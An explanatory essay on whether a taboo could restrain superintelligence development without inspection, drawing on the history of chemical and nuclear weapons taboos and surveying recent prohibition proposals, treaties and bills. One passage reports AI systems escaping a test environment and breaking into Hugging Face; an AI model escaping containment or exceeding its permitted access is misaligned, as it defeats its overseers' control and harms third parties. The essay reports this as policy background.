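# Could a taboo restrain the development of frontier AI or superintelligence without inspection?

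## What is a taboo, and what does it mean to rely on one without inspection?

Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Since 2025, scientists, politicians and campaigners have called on states to prohibit its development. Some also want the work itself to become shameful, as making chemical weapons or cloning humans is now. Scholars of international politics call a prohibition that strong a taboo, and the best-known is the one against using nuclear weapons in war.

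Suppose two rival states each have the money, chips and engineers to try to build superintelligence. Both governments have publicly condemned it, but neither lets the other's officials into the data centres where its companies train AI systems, and each suspects that the other might be trying anyway. Possibly nothing is stopping them, and the condemnations are just talk. But leaders might also fear getting caught or want to stay respectable, or perhaps nobody in either government has ever proposed building it. These kinds of restraint differ greatly in how much they depend on what the other side can see.

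### Norms, stigma, taboos and laws

A norm is a shared expectation about how states, companies or people ought to behave. The main difficulty is that the expectation must be shared. The political scientist Martha Finnemore writes in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (2017) that American officials spoke out against commercial cyber espionage without creating a norm against it. A norm began to form only when China, the UK and other G20 countries signed on. Whether the two governments above have a norm against superintelligence, or have only issued two press statements, depends on whether each thinks the expectation applies to itself.

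A norm can survive people breaking it. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) discusses the American insistence on keeping land mines in South Korea. The US government kept explaining why it had to keep them, which would have been unnecessary without a norm against mines. Others' reactions to a breach reveal the norm, and the reaction to look for is stigma, the loss of standing for those who do, fund or defend a condemned activity.

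A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable or shameful, not just against their interests. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) associates taboos with absoluteness, "taken-for-grantedness", and an expectation that something awful will follow a violation. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) adds that the nuclear taboo has a bright line, a limit so clear that all observers agree whether someone has crossed it. She also notes that leaders were already using the word in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of not using nuclear weapons, so people can call something a taboo well before it has become one. She doesn't dismiss this early use as rhetoric, because leaders who believe in a taboo may act on the belief.

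Finally, a prohibition is a written rule, in a law or treaty, that forbids an activity. It may or may not have a taboo behind it. Copyright law forbids sharing music and film files, but Finnemore notes that the lawyers who enforce it are fighting a social norm that accepts sharing. Few people lose standing for pirating an album. Treaties can also lack the support of a social norm. Finnemore cites Saudi Arabia, which has signed the convention on discrimination against women, as a reminder that governments accept obligations they then refuse to carry out.

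The stigma against using nuclear weapons developed without a law against it. In 2005 Tannenwald wrote that there was no explicit legal ban on their use like the one on chemical weapons, and that the United States and the other nuclear powers had consistently voted against resolutions declaring such use illegal. Yet many uses that American officials had once found plausible had become practically unthinkable. The taboo was already decades old in July 2017, when, according to the international relations website E-IR, 122 countries adopted a treaty with a categorical prohibition.

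Writing a rule down still helps. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that it settles what counts as a violation, which is often disputed, and gives states procedures for coordinating their disapproval. This matters more when the line between permitted and forbidden conduct is unclear than when a violation is as obvious as a nuclear explosion.

### How a taboo restrains

Realists, who explain what states do by power and material interest, doubt that taboos restrain anyone. They think a state abstains only because it has calculated that doing so serves its interests. Tannenwald replies that the non-use of nuclear weapons can't be understood without the taboo, though she doesn't claim that the taboo explains most of it. She argues that norms make a course of action more or less likely but don't determine the outcome. If she is right, a taboo can work in three ways, adapted here from her account.

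The simplest reason for a government to hold back is fear that others will punish it with sanctions, trade cutoffs or force. Any two states that can hurt each other can make such threats without a taboo. With a taboo, states that the act has not harmed also join in the punishment because they find the act intolerable. Finnemore and Sikkink point to the near-universal sanctions on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, which they think states could not have coordinated without the established rules on chemical and biological weapons.

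The threat of punishment deters would-be violators only if they think someone may discover the violation, whether or not anyone eventually does. A modest chance of exposure can be enough if the penalty is heavy, and exposure may come years later, through a defector. But would-be violators need some reason to expect exposure, and it must still be possible to punish them when it comes. A state that already had a working superintelligence might be very hard to sanction.

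Concern for reputation and identity is the next route, and the two work differently. Finnemore observes that states chafe at norms but conform anyway to keep their standing in a group they care about. Price (2013), a historian of the chemical weapons taboo, wrote after that year's gas attack in Syria that both sides in the war denied having used chemical weapons. He took the denials as evidence that the taboo still held, since no one who wanted acceptance as a legitimate state could admit to using gas. But a government can also protect its reputation by denying a violation. Denial is hard to keep up when there are victims and journalists, and much easier when a government has trained an AI system in a closed building and nobody has asked. Restraint based on reputation therefore depends on exposure about as much as restraint based on punishment does.

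A taboo can work without inspection when it is part of a leader's identity. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded American forces in Korea, later described using nuclear weapons, except in retaliation or to ensure the homeland's survival, as "the ultimate in immorality". Tannenwald quotes him to show that some leaders objected to the act itself and not only to what the world would think of it. A commander who believes this does not need watching, but his successor may not share the belief.

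In the last route, nobody proposes the act, so nobody has to resist temptation. Tannenwald gives the example of Sweden and Switzerland in *The Nuclear Taboo*, a later book with the same title as the article. Both countries once assumed that they would acquire nuclear weapons as simply the latest military technology, but when the book came out in 2007, she wrote that no one in either country thought that way any more. This kind of restraint doesn't depend on anyone seeing a violation, or even imagining that they might be seen.

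It is also the slowest to develop. Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle in which campaigners first persuade some states to adopt a norm, then a larger number follow in a rush, and people stop debating it only at the end. Many norms never get that far. For women's suffrage, the persuasion stage alone took more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930, by which time twenty states had adopted it. A norm against building superintelligence is nowhere near the end of that cycle, since companies and governments openly discuss building it.

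Suppose officials in one of the two rival states sincerely regard superintelligence as unthinkable. Officials in the other cannot see this, because a state that never considers building superintelligence looks the same from outside as one that is building it in secret. A government that suspects its rival of cheating may start to reconsider its own restraint. So a taboo may have to both restrain each state and let each believe that the other is restrained.

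The nuclear taboo had the advantage of a public record. Tannenwald lists repeated behaviour among the ways it grew: years of non-use, for whatever reasons, became a convention and then an obligation. Everyone could see that non-use continued, since a state cannot drop a nuclear bomb on an enemy without the world finding out. Years of not developing superintelligence would leave no such record. The route that depends least on observation once established may therefore need a good deal of it to develop.

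### Use, possession and development

It matters which act a taboo condemns. The nuclear taboo condemns first use, but largely not possession. Tannenwald notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five states to keep nuclear weapons pending disarmament and to prepare to use them. Campaigners have tried to extend the stigma to possession, but the states that own the weapons have steadily resisted.

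Using a weapon is an event, usually with victims. Possessing weapons means keeping objects somewhere, and arsenals need storage, guards and maintenance. Developing a weapon involves people working, mostly indoors, on something that does not exist yet, and their work may look the same as permitted research for long stretches.

Some states have still tried to forbid development. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles, and each agreed "not to develop, test, or deploy" such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. Research stayed legal, and neither side could have checked the other's laboratories anyway. That left open where research ends and development begins. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, a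 paper written in support of missile defence, found one answer in testimony given when the Senate considered the treaty, which was that development begins when testing begins. An advantage of this definition is that a violation would start with something outsiders might detect.

*SDI and the ABM Treaty* (Irish, 1986) describes how Reagan administration officials surprised the world in October 1985 by declaring that the treaty permitted the development and testing of new kinds of missile defence. The treaty described a defensive system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, and the dispute was over whether it also covered devices that nobody had invented in 1972. After strong protests, the administration maintained that its new reading was legally correct but said it would keep observing the old one for the time being. A rule against superintelligence would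 face a similar difficulty, because superintelligence has not been invented yet either.

How hard it would be to observe the development of superintelligence depends on how companies make frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They start with specialised chips that perform many simple calculations in parallel and that only a handful of firms can design or manufacture. Companies install these chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres, which can draw as much electricity as a town. Engineers then start a training run, in which software feeds the system enormous quantities of text, images and computer code and gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the system becomes good at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months. In further rounds of training, the system attempts tasks such as programming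 or mathematics, and the software reinforces whatever worked. At the end, the developer has a file of weights, which an employee can copy like any other file, although running the system at scale also takes a lot of chips. Before any release, the developer tests the system and often has its own staff use it to write software and sometimes to do research towards the next system. This internal use can last for months, and the company has no obligation to release the system at all.

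Years may pass between designing a nuclear weapon, stockpiling it and using it, if it is ever used, but an AI system goes through these stages with little time between them. The developer possesses the system when the training run finishes, or somewhat before, and uses it the first time an engineer gives it a task. People who fear losing control of a superintelligence think this could happen from about that moment on. They ask for a taboo on development because, in their view, a taboo on use would come too late, and one on possession hardly any earlier.

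That is the hardest of the three to observe, and harder for AI than it was for missile defence. An interceptor has to fly before anyone will trust it, but an AI developer can do the forbidden work and test the result in the same building, with the same chips and staff, as its ordinary business.

### Inspection and outside observation

Inspection is access that a state or company grants to outsiders so that they can check compliance, on site or inside its computer systems. The two rival states have refused it, but each can still use outside observation, which covers everything a state can learn without the other's consent, whether from satellites, trade data, espionage, leaks or products on public sale. Verification is the broader term for any process that establishes whether a party is keeping a commitment, through inspection, outside observation or both.

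The ABM Treaty illustrates verification without inspection. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the parties could check compliance by "national technical means", such as their own satellites, and the treaty was the first to forbid each side from interfering with the other's. States that would never admit foreign inspectors to a data centre might conceivably make a similar promise, such as not to disguise data centres or falsify records of chip sales.

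The ABM Treaty dealt with launchers and radars, which are large and stand in the open, and it did not restrict laboratory research. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power lines, but the images don't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a system that both governments have condemned. To find out, a rival needs a spy, an intercepted message or an employee who talks. Without inspection, each state may form a fair idea of the size of the other's AI effort but would have to guess at its purpose. Any restraint that came from fear of punishment or damage to reputation would depend on that guess.

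## Who wants superintelligence prohibited, and how would they enforce it?

No government with a leading AI industry has condemned superintelligence as the two rival states above have. Calls for a prohibition come from scientists, campaigners and a minority of legislators, who disagree about what exactly to forbid and how to enforce it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a prohibition is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it: scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support going ahead. The institute announced the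 launch in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a web page now dated five months after the launch.

The unusual list of signatories includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies current AI, as well as five Nobel laureates, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama, also signed, as did Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Hardin counted hundreds of names at the launch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number in the tens of thousands by late 2025, after members of the public had joined.

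The statement's signatories agree on little else, so their shared support for prohibiting superintelligence is a good start for a norm. But they signed as individuals, and the best-known officials among them had left office. A norm between states needs states to sign on, as they did for commercial cyber espionage, and none has signed this statement.

The signatories also differ on what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a request for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Moore's language is typical of a taboo, while Russell's would suit ordinary safety regulation, such as aircraft certification. The two conditions for lifting the prohibition allow both readings, but they fit badly with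 the absoluteness that Tannenwald associates with taboos. Nobody proposes, for example, to permit chemical weapons once scientists agree that they are safe. A conditional rule might still carry stigma until its conditions are met, but campaigners would have to shame companies for doing something that may later be allowed.

### Red lines, compute caps and a book

In September 2025, a month before the statement, the journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people had signed it. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They left the choice of lines to governments, though the campaign's examples included giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without permission. A government could accept both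 of those limits and still try to build superintelligence.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, had already published a more detailed plan in March 2025. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence in one system, and that people can get most of the benefits of AI from tools that lack at least one of the three. He would therefore cap training runs at 10²⁷ operations (single additions or multiplications), limit how fast anyone may run a system, and make developers liable for harm done by the most dangerous kinds. Much of the enforcement would be built into the chips, which would report their location and stop working unless their authorisation was renewed. Accepting such chips would count as inspection, even without visits from inspectors.

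Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are more pessimistic. Their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity will go extinct if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted by Scher and colleagues). They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, or to publish research on more powerful methods. They think other powers should be prepared to destroy an unmonitored data centre if the state that built it ignores all warnings.

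How much restraint a taboo has to produce depends on whether one superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone. If it would, the taboo fails as soon as anyone builds one, even if nearly every state respects it. The taboo on chemical weapons, by contrast, could survive the gas attack in Syria. Someone who worries mainly about the speed of AI progress, or about a few companies gaining too much power, can still value a taboo that slows most developers down.

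### A draft treaty, step by step

Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, offer their November 2025 draft agreement as an example of how the prohibition in the October statement could work in practice. Its basic rule is that nobody may develop superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its executive council, which could later admit others. The draft aims for global membership because partial restraint would gain little time. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped but let others continue.

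Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce something dangerous, so the draft regulates runs by size. It forbids runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allows anyone to carry out smaller ones. The upper limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and developers have already passed it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing systems, but companies could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because the same amount of computation yields more capability each year as methods improve.

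The coalition would struggle to enforce these limits without knowing where the chips are. Its members would find existing chips, move them into monitored facilities, and track new ones from the few firms that make them. Outside those facilities, nobody would be allowed more computing power than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, provide. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. The chip limit supports the training limit by slowing large training runs. If each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, sixteen would take two weeks to reach the lower threshold but about four years to reach the upper one.

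Under the draft, intelligence agencies and police would find the chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which outsiders visit a site because they suspect a violation. Inspectors would then have continuous physical access to the chips, at least at first, to check whether the owner was running an existing system or training a new one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later handle some of this monitoring.

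Controlling chips would still not be enough, because a better algorithm could make a small training run dangerous. The draft also forbids research that would advance frontier AI or make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would find this ban the hardest part to enforce, because an algorithm takes up no floor space and draws no power. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. A taboo could help most here, because researchers who found the work shameful would be more likely to refuse it or to report colleagues who did it.

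The draft includes both inducements and threats for states that stay outside. Members could offer security and access to computing for permitted uses. They would refuse to sell holdouts AI chips or the equipment to make them, and could impose sanctions and visa bans. If a state kept trying to develop superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt its work.

Scher and colleagues admit that their draft agreement would mean giving up some useful AI and the American lead, that inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, that the controls could help authoritarian governments, and that the political will for it does not exist. They make verification central because the parties do not trust each other, but that distrust also makes governments reluctant to let in the other side's inspectors. The agreement would therefore work best between states that had already overcome some of their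 distrust.

### The bills in Washington and London

Legislators took up the idea of prohibiting superintelligence in September 2026. That July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI systems had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Other companies then reported similar incidents.

News reports date the American bill to both 3 and 23 September because its sponsors publicised it twice. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, before its full text was public. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders' office, called it "forthcoming legislation", but some outlets reported that the bill was introduced that day, including MeriTalk in *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent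 AI*. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their target in September. Their one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September, they had changed this to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

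The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The ban would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists examples, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. Companies could not train or modify such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. They would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. The department could also inspect powerful models and order companies to disable dangerous ones, according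 to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

People who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A court or regulator could dissolve an offending company, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison may have some stigmatising effect even if the bill never passes. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Such employees would be among the first to notice a violation.

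At the start of December 2026, neither bill had left committee. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, wanted a ban at the top of the party's agenda, and Sanders demanded one again on the Senate floor on 2 December. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027, and President Trump could veto any bill that Congress passes.

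Trump told the UN General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* attributes the remark partly to a misunderstanding of the term. Trump also announced that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". If the usage catches on, campaigners will have to stigmatise a term that also covers ordinary AI, such as spam filters.

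The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is even less likely to become law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a ban on developing, deploying or operating AI that could seriously damage national security by subverting or displacing human authorities. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that might go into building such a system.

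More than 70 members of both Houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Parliament scheduled the second reading, the main debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to go much further, because bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

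Even if both bills passed, they would bind only people within reach of American or British courts. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, concedes in Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* that a national law cannot stop someone from developing superintelligence elsewhere. He thinks only international agreements can. Both bills would oblige their governments to seek such agreements, and the American one would add export controls. Sanders's model for these agreements is the nuclear diplomacy of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. That example supports the case for inspection, because under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants.

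A domestic ban in the United States might still reassure rival governments a little. They could follow American court cases and licensing decisions in the news, and they would know that an employee might report a secret project to the police. They would be less reassured if the American government itself ran the project.

### Prohibition and "pacing"

In September 2026 the heads of three leading AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for "pacing" AI development. Like a prohibition, pacing asks companies to hold back, but it would let them continue towards superintelligence at a controlled speed and under certain conditions. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, objects that slowing down does nothing about the danger of reaching superintelligence. ControlAI has given congressional offices a draft bill that would ban superintelligence while letting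 other AI development continue. Supporters of pacing can reply that extra time is useful if researchers spend it learning how to control these systems. Much of the disagreement is over whether researchers can learn enough in time.

The company leaders made their proposals more specific on 30 November. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. He also wrote that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Under their proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Their phrasing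 assumes that superintelligence will exist and that the task is to regulate its growth.

The October 2025 statement differs from what Altman and Brockman want, though the two may seem close on Russell's reading because the statement also has conditions. It calls for development to stop until scientists broadly agree and the public consents. OpenAI's proposal would let development continue, one threshold at a time, as long as developers can show that their safeguards are good enough. The proposal gives the public no veto, and a developer that meets its standard has no reason to be ashamed.

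Pacing could hinder a taboo because a company that announces a six-week delay is also announcing that it intends to start in the seventh week, and it may gain a reputation for prudence by doing so. But a company cannot easily dismiss the danger as fantasy once its chief executive has asked for a law against moving too fast.

Promises of this kind are also difficult to check. An outsider cannot count the days between a model's completion and its first use in research without access to the company's records. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly addressed this problem by proposing to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, which is a form of inspection. Company leaders have also made larger steps conditional on what their rivals do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and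 countries had paused too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A leader who sets this condition would need to verify that rivals had paused before joining them, and that they remained paused afterwards.

### Does anyone propose a taboo alone?

The proposals differ in what they would rely on if governments adopted them.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What it relies on |
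|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence, until its two conditions hold | Condemnation, with no mechanism for enforcing the prohibition |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Uses and behaviours of AI that governments select | Enforcement that governments have yet to design |
| Aguirre's plan | Training and running AI above fixed limits | Inspection through the chips, and liability |
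| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | Further progress towards superintelligence | Inspection, outside observation and the threat of force |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Inspection, outside observation, export controls, sanctions and disruption |
| US bill | Superintelligence and its precursors, with a pause on other advanced AI | Inspection and criminal law at home, export controls and agreements abroad |
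| UK bill | Superintelligence, with limits on its precursors | Monitoring at home, agreements abroad |
| Pacing | Nothing permanently | Company promises, outside evaluators and possibly legislation |

Only the statement relies on condemnation alone, and that is weak evidence that its signatories think condemnation would be enough. The statement is a single sentence, too short to set out an inspection regime, and a longer text would probably have lost some signatories. Nearly everyone who has worked out how to enforce a prohibition includes some form of verification. Politicians who have not endorsed a ban often want verification too. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wants a deal that is "enforceable, verifiable".

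It is less clear that these advocates regard stigma as preparation for verification. Some campaigners argue that stigma has to come before regulation, but Scher and colleagues write about political will, and Sanders and Casar rely on prison sentences. The way advocates use the statement is better evidence. Miotti cites the signatures as a sign of growing momentum towards an international ban, and Scher and colleagues start from the statement's demand and propose how to implement it. Both treat public condemnation as a way of moving governments towards an agreement, which is close to treating it as preparation, although neither claims that building superintelligence must first become unthinkable.

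Most of these people did not design their proposals to work without inspection, so a taboo alone is a fallback for them. They may have to rely on it for some time, because the American president wants to encourage superintelligence and the British government has rejected a ban. Inspection on the scale of the MIRI draft would also need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, which campaigners do not need in order to condemn the work.

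## Why did the taboos on chemical and nuclear weapons hold?

Most people who want superintelligence prohibited see a taboo without inspection as a fallback. Governments relied on a similar taboo for about seventy years to keep poison gas out of war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but did not provide for inspections, and states had no general inspection system until the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Strong states mostly followed the ban when they fought each other, but several broke it against opponents who could not retaliate with gas.

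### The record on poison gas

Under the Protocol, states agreed not to use poison gas or bacteriological weapons in war. They could still develop, make and stockpile both. Many governments also reserved the right to reply in kind, so in practice they had promised only not to use these weapons first.

The ban on chemical weapons began partly by accident. As Price and Tannenwald explain in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), delegates at The Hague in 1899 forbade gas shells before anybody had developed them, largely because they thought the ban wouldn't matter. In the First World War, Germany released chlorine from cylinders, and the other main armies soon used gas too. Afterwards, lobbyists for the chemical industry and for gas warfare exaggerated the harm future gas attacks would do, hoping to win tariffs and save the armies' gas departments. This frightened people and led to new demands for a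 ban.

US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes pushed a ban on gas warfare through the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, although a subcommittee of experts had unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon. The treaty containing the ban never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol. When diplomats negotiated the Protocol, they could tell themselves that they were only reaffirming an old rule.

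In the Second World War, the main European belligerents all had gas but, with at most a few local exceptions, did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Germany also had nerve agents, which were deadlier and which the Allies had not developed. The German government was meanwhile murdering people with gas on an enormous scale in extermination camps, so its restraint on the battlefield can't have come from a general revulsion against gassing people.

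The best-known violations since 1925 happened elsewhere.

| User and victims | Main period | Could the victims reply in kind? | What other states did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, in Ethiopia | 1935–36 | No | Imposed sanctions over the invasion, without an oil embargo, and lifted them in 1936 |
| Japan, in China | 1937–45 | Hardly | The United States threatened retaliation from 1942 |
| Egypt, in Yemen | 1963–67 | No | Very little |
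| Iraq, against Iran and Iraqi Kurds | 1983–88 | Hardly | Condemned the use of gas at the UN, without sanctions |
| Syria, against rebels and civilians | 2013–18 | Hardly | Pressed Syria to disarm; the United States launched missile strikes in 2017 and 2018 |

Italy, Egypt, Iraq and Syria had all joined the Protocol before they used gas. Japan had signed but not ratified it.

Violators seldom defended gas as a weapon. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price observes that users of gas helped to mark it as aberrant by refusing to admit they had used it. Iraq admitted using gas only in the last year of its war with Iran, and even then claimed to support the general rule against it. By contrast, in the 1920s an American senator argued against ratifying the Protocol on the grounds that gas was more humane than shrapnel.

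But the taboo protected some people better than others. Price and Tannenwald connect this inequality with an old distinction between "civilised" and "uncivilised" nations. Italian officials argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation, and some European observers concluded that the use of gas in a colonial war was little guide to what would happen in Europe. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister used the distinction against Europeans, telling them that they could hold their view of chemical weapons because they lived on a peaceful continent.

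The Syrian attack of August 2013 drew a far stronger reaction than Egypt's attacks had. In *The World's Red Line* (2013), Price notes that more than 100,000 deaths in the civil war had not moved the United States towards intervening, while the gas attack did. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under the threat of American strikes, and in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), Price counted this as a sign that the attack had reinforced the taboo. He was too hopeful about Syria, whose forces used chlorine and sarin again in later years, after inspectors had overseen the destruction of its declared stocks. Neither the taboo nor inspection stopped a government fighting for survival from using chemical weapons, though inspectors helped expose the violations.

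### Fear, military habit or taboo?

Fear of retaliation in kind fits the list of violations well, because each victim had little or no gas of its own. It also fits Japan's behaviour, since Japan used gas against China but not in any sustained way against the United States. Germany and Britain warned each other that they would retaliate, and neither needed an inspector to know whether the other had used gas, because soldiers would have known within minutes.

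Price and Tannenwald object that armies have also refrained from using gas when they did not fear retaliation. They list the wars in Korea and Algeria, among others, and the American campaign against Japan, in which gas would have been very effective against troops dug into tunnels on Pacific islands. Their list also includes Vietnam, which is a less clear example because American forces used tear gas and herbicides there and denied that the Geneva Protocol covered them. They add that fear of retaliation doesn't explain why countries treated gas differently from other weapons. Britain and Germany could also retaliate against bombing and submarine attacks, but they still burned each other's cities and sank each other's merchant ships.

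In *Which norms matter*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1997) compares the same three kinds of warfare but reaches a different conclusion. Between the wars, governments had tried to restrict gas, the bombing of civilians and submarine attacks on merchant ships, and only the restriction on gas survived. Legro doubts that the strength of the rules explains this, because the rule on submarines was at least as clear. He looks instead at each armed service's beliefs about how to win a war. The German army planned to advance fast, and gas slows an advance by contaminating ground and forcing soldiers into masks, but submarine officers had built their profession around sinking ships. When Churchill asked in July 1944 for a cold-blooded study of using gas against Germany, his military planners advised against it.

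This counts against the hope that condemnation alone will work, but Legro's explanation overlaps with Price's. Armies were unprepared for gas warfare partly because legal and moral objections had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. Price and Tannenwald report that the main studies of the war all attribute the restraint to a mixture of mutual threats, abhorrence and unpreparedness, and that none dismisses the norm as irrelevant.

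In the Second World War in Europe, fear of retaliation and military habit were probably the main immediate reasons that gas was kept off the battlefield. The taboo had contributed earlier by setting gas apart from other weapons, so that officers neglected it and leaders hesitated to use it. The taboo seems to have mattered more in wars where the other side could not retaliate, though it sometimes failed in them. A rule that depended only on abhorrence would have been at risk in 1940, when British commanders planned to spray gas on the beaches if Germany invaded.

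### Nuclear weapons: taboo or tradition?

The case for a nuclear taboo also starts with conflicts in which fear of retaliation poorly explains restraint. For about ten years after 1945, the United States had a near-monopoly on nuclear weapons, yet it did not use them in the crises over Berlin, Korea, Indochina or the islands off Taiwan. Nor did it use them in its later wars against Vietnam and Iraq, neither of which had nuclear weapons.

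At first, there was no clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons. American bombers had already burned most of Japan's large cities, and the atomic attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki continued that campaign with a new weapon. President Truman then began to set the bomb apart by putting it under civilian control. His successor, Eisenhower, and the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, tried to reverse this and make small nuclear weapons as usable as any others. Records of their discussions in the spring of 1953 about how to end the Korean War suggest that hostile public opinion worried them more than any material obstacle. They had to take the public's objection into account even though they didn't share it.

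Later officials increasingly objected to using nuclear weapons themselves. During the 1958 crisis over the islands of Quemoy and Matsu, State Department officials who thought Dulles was too eager to use nuclear weapons gave him estimates of how many civilians an attack would kill, which may have made him more cautious. During the 1991 Gulf War, one senior official reportedly dismissed the nuclear option by saying, "We just don't do things like that."

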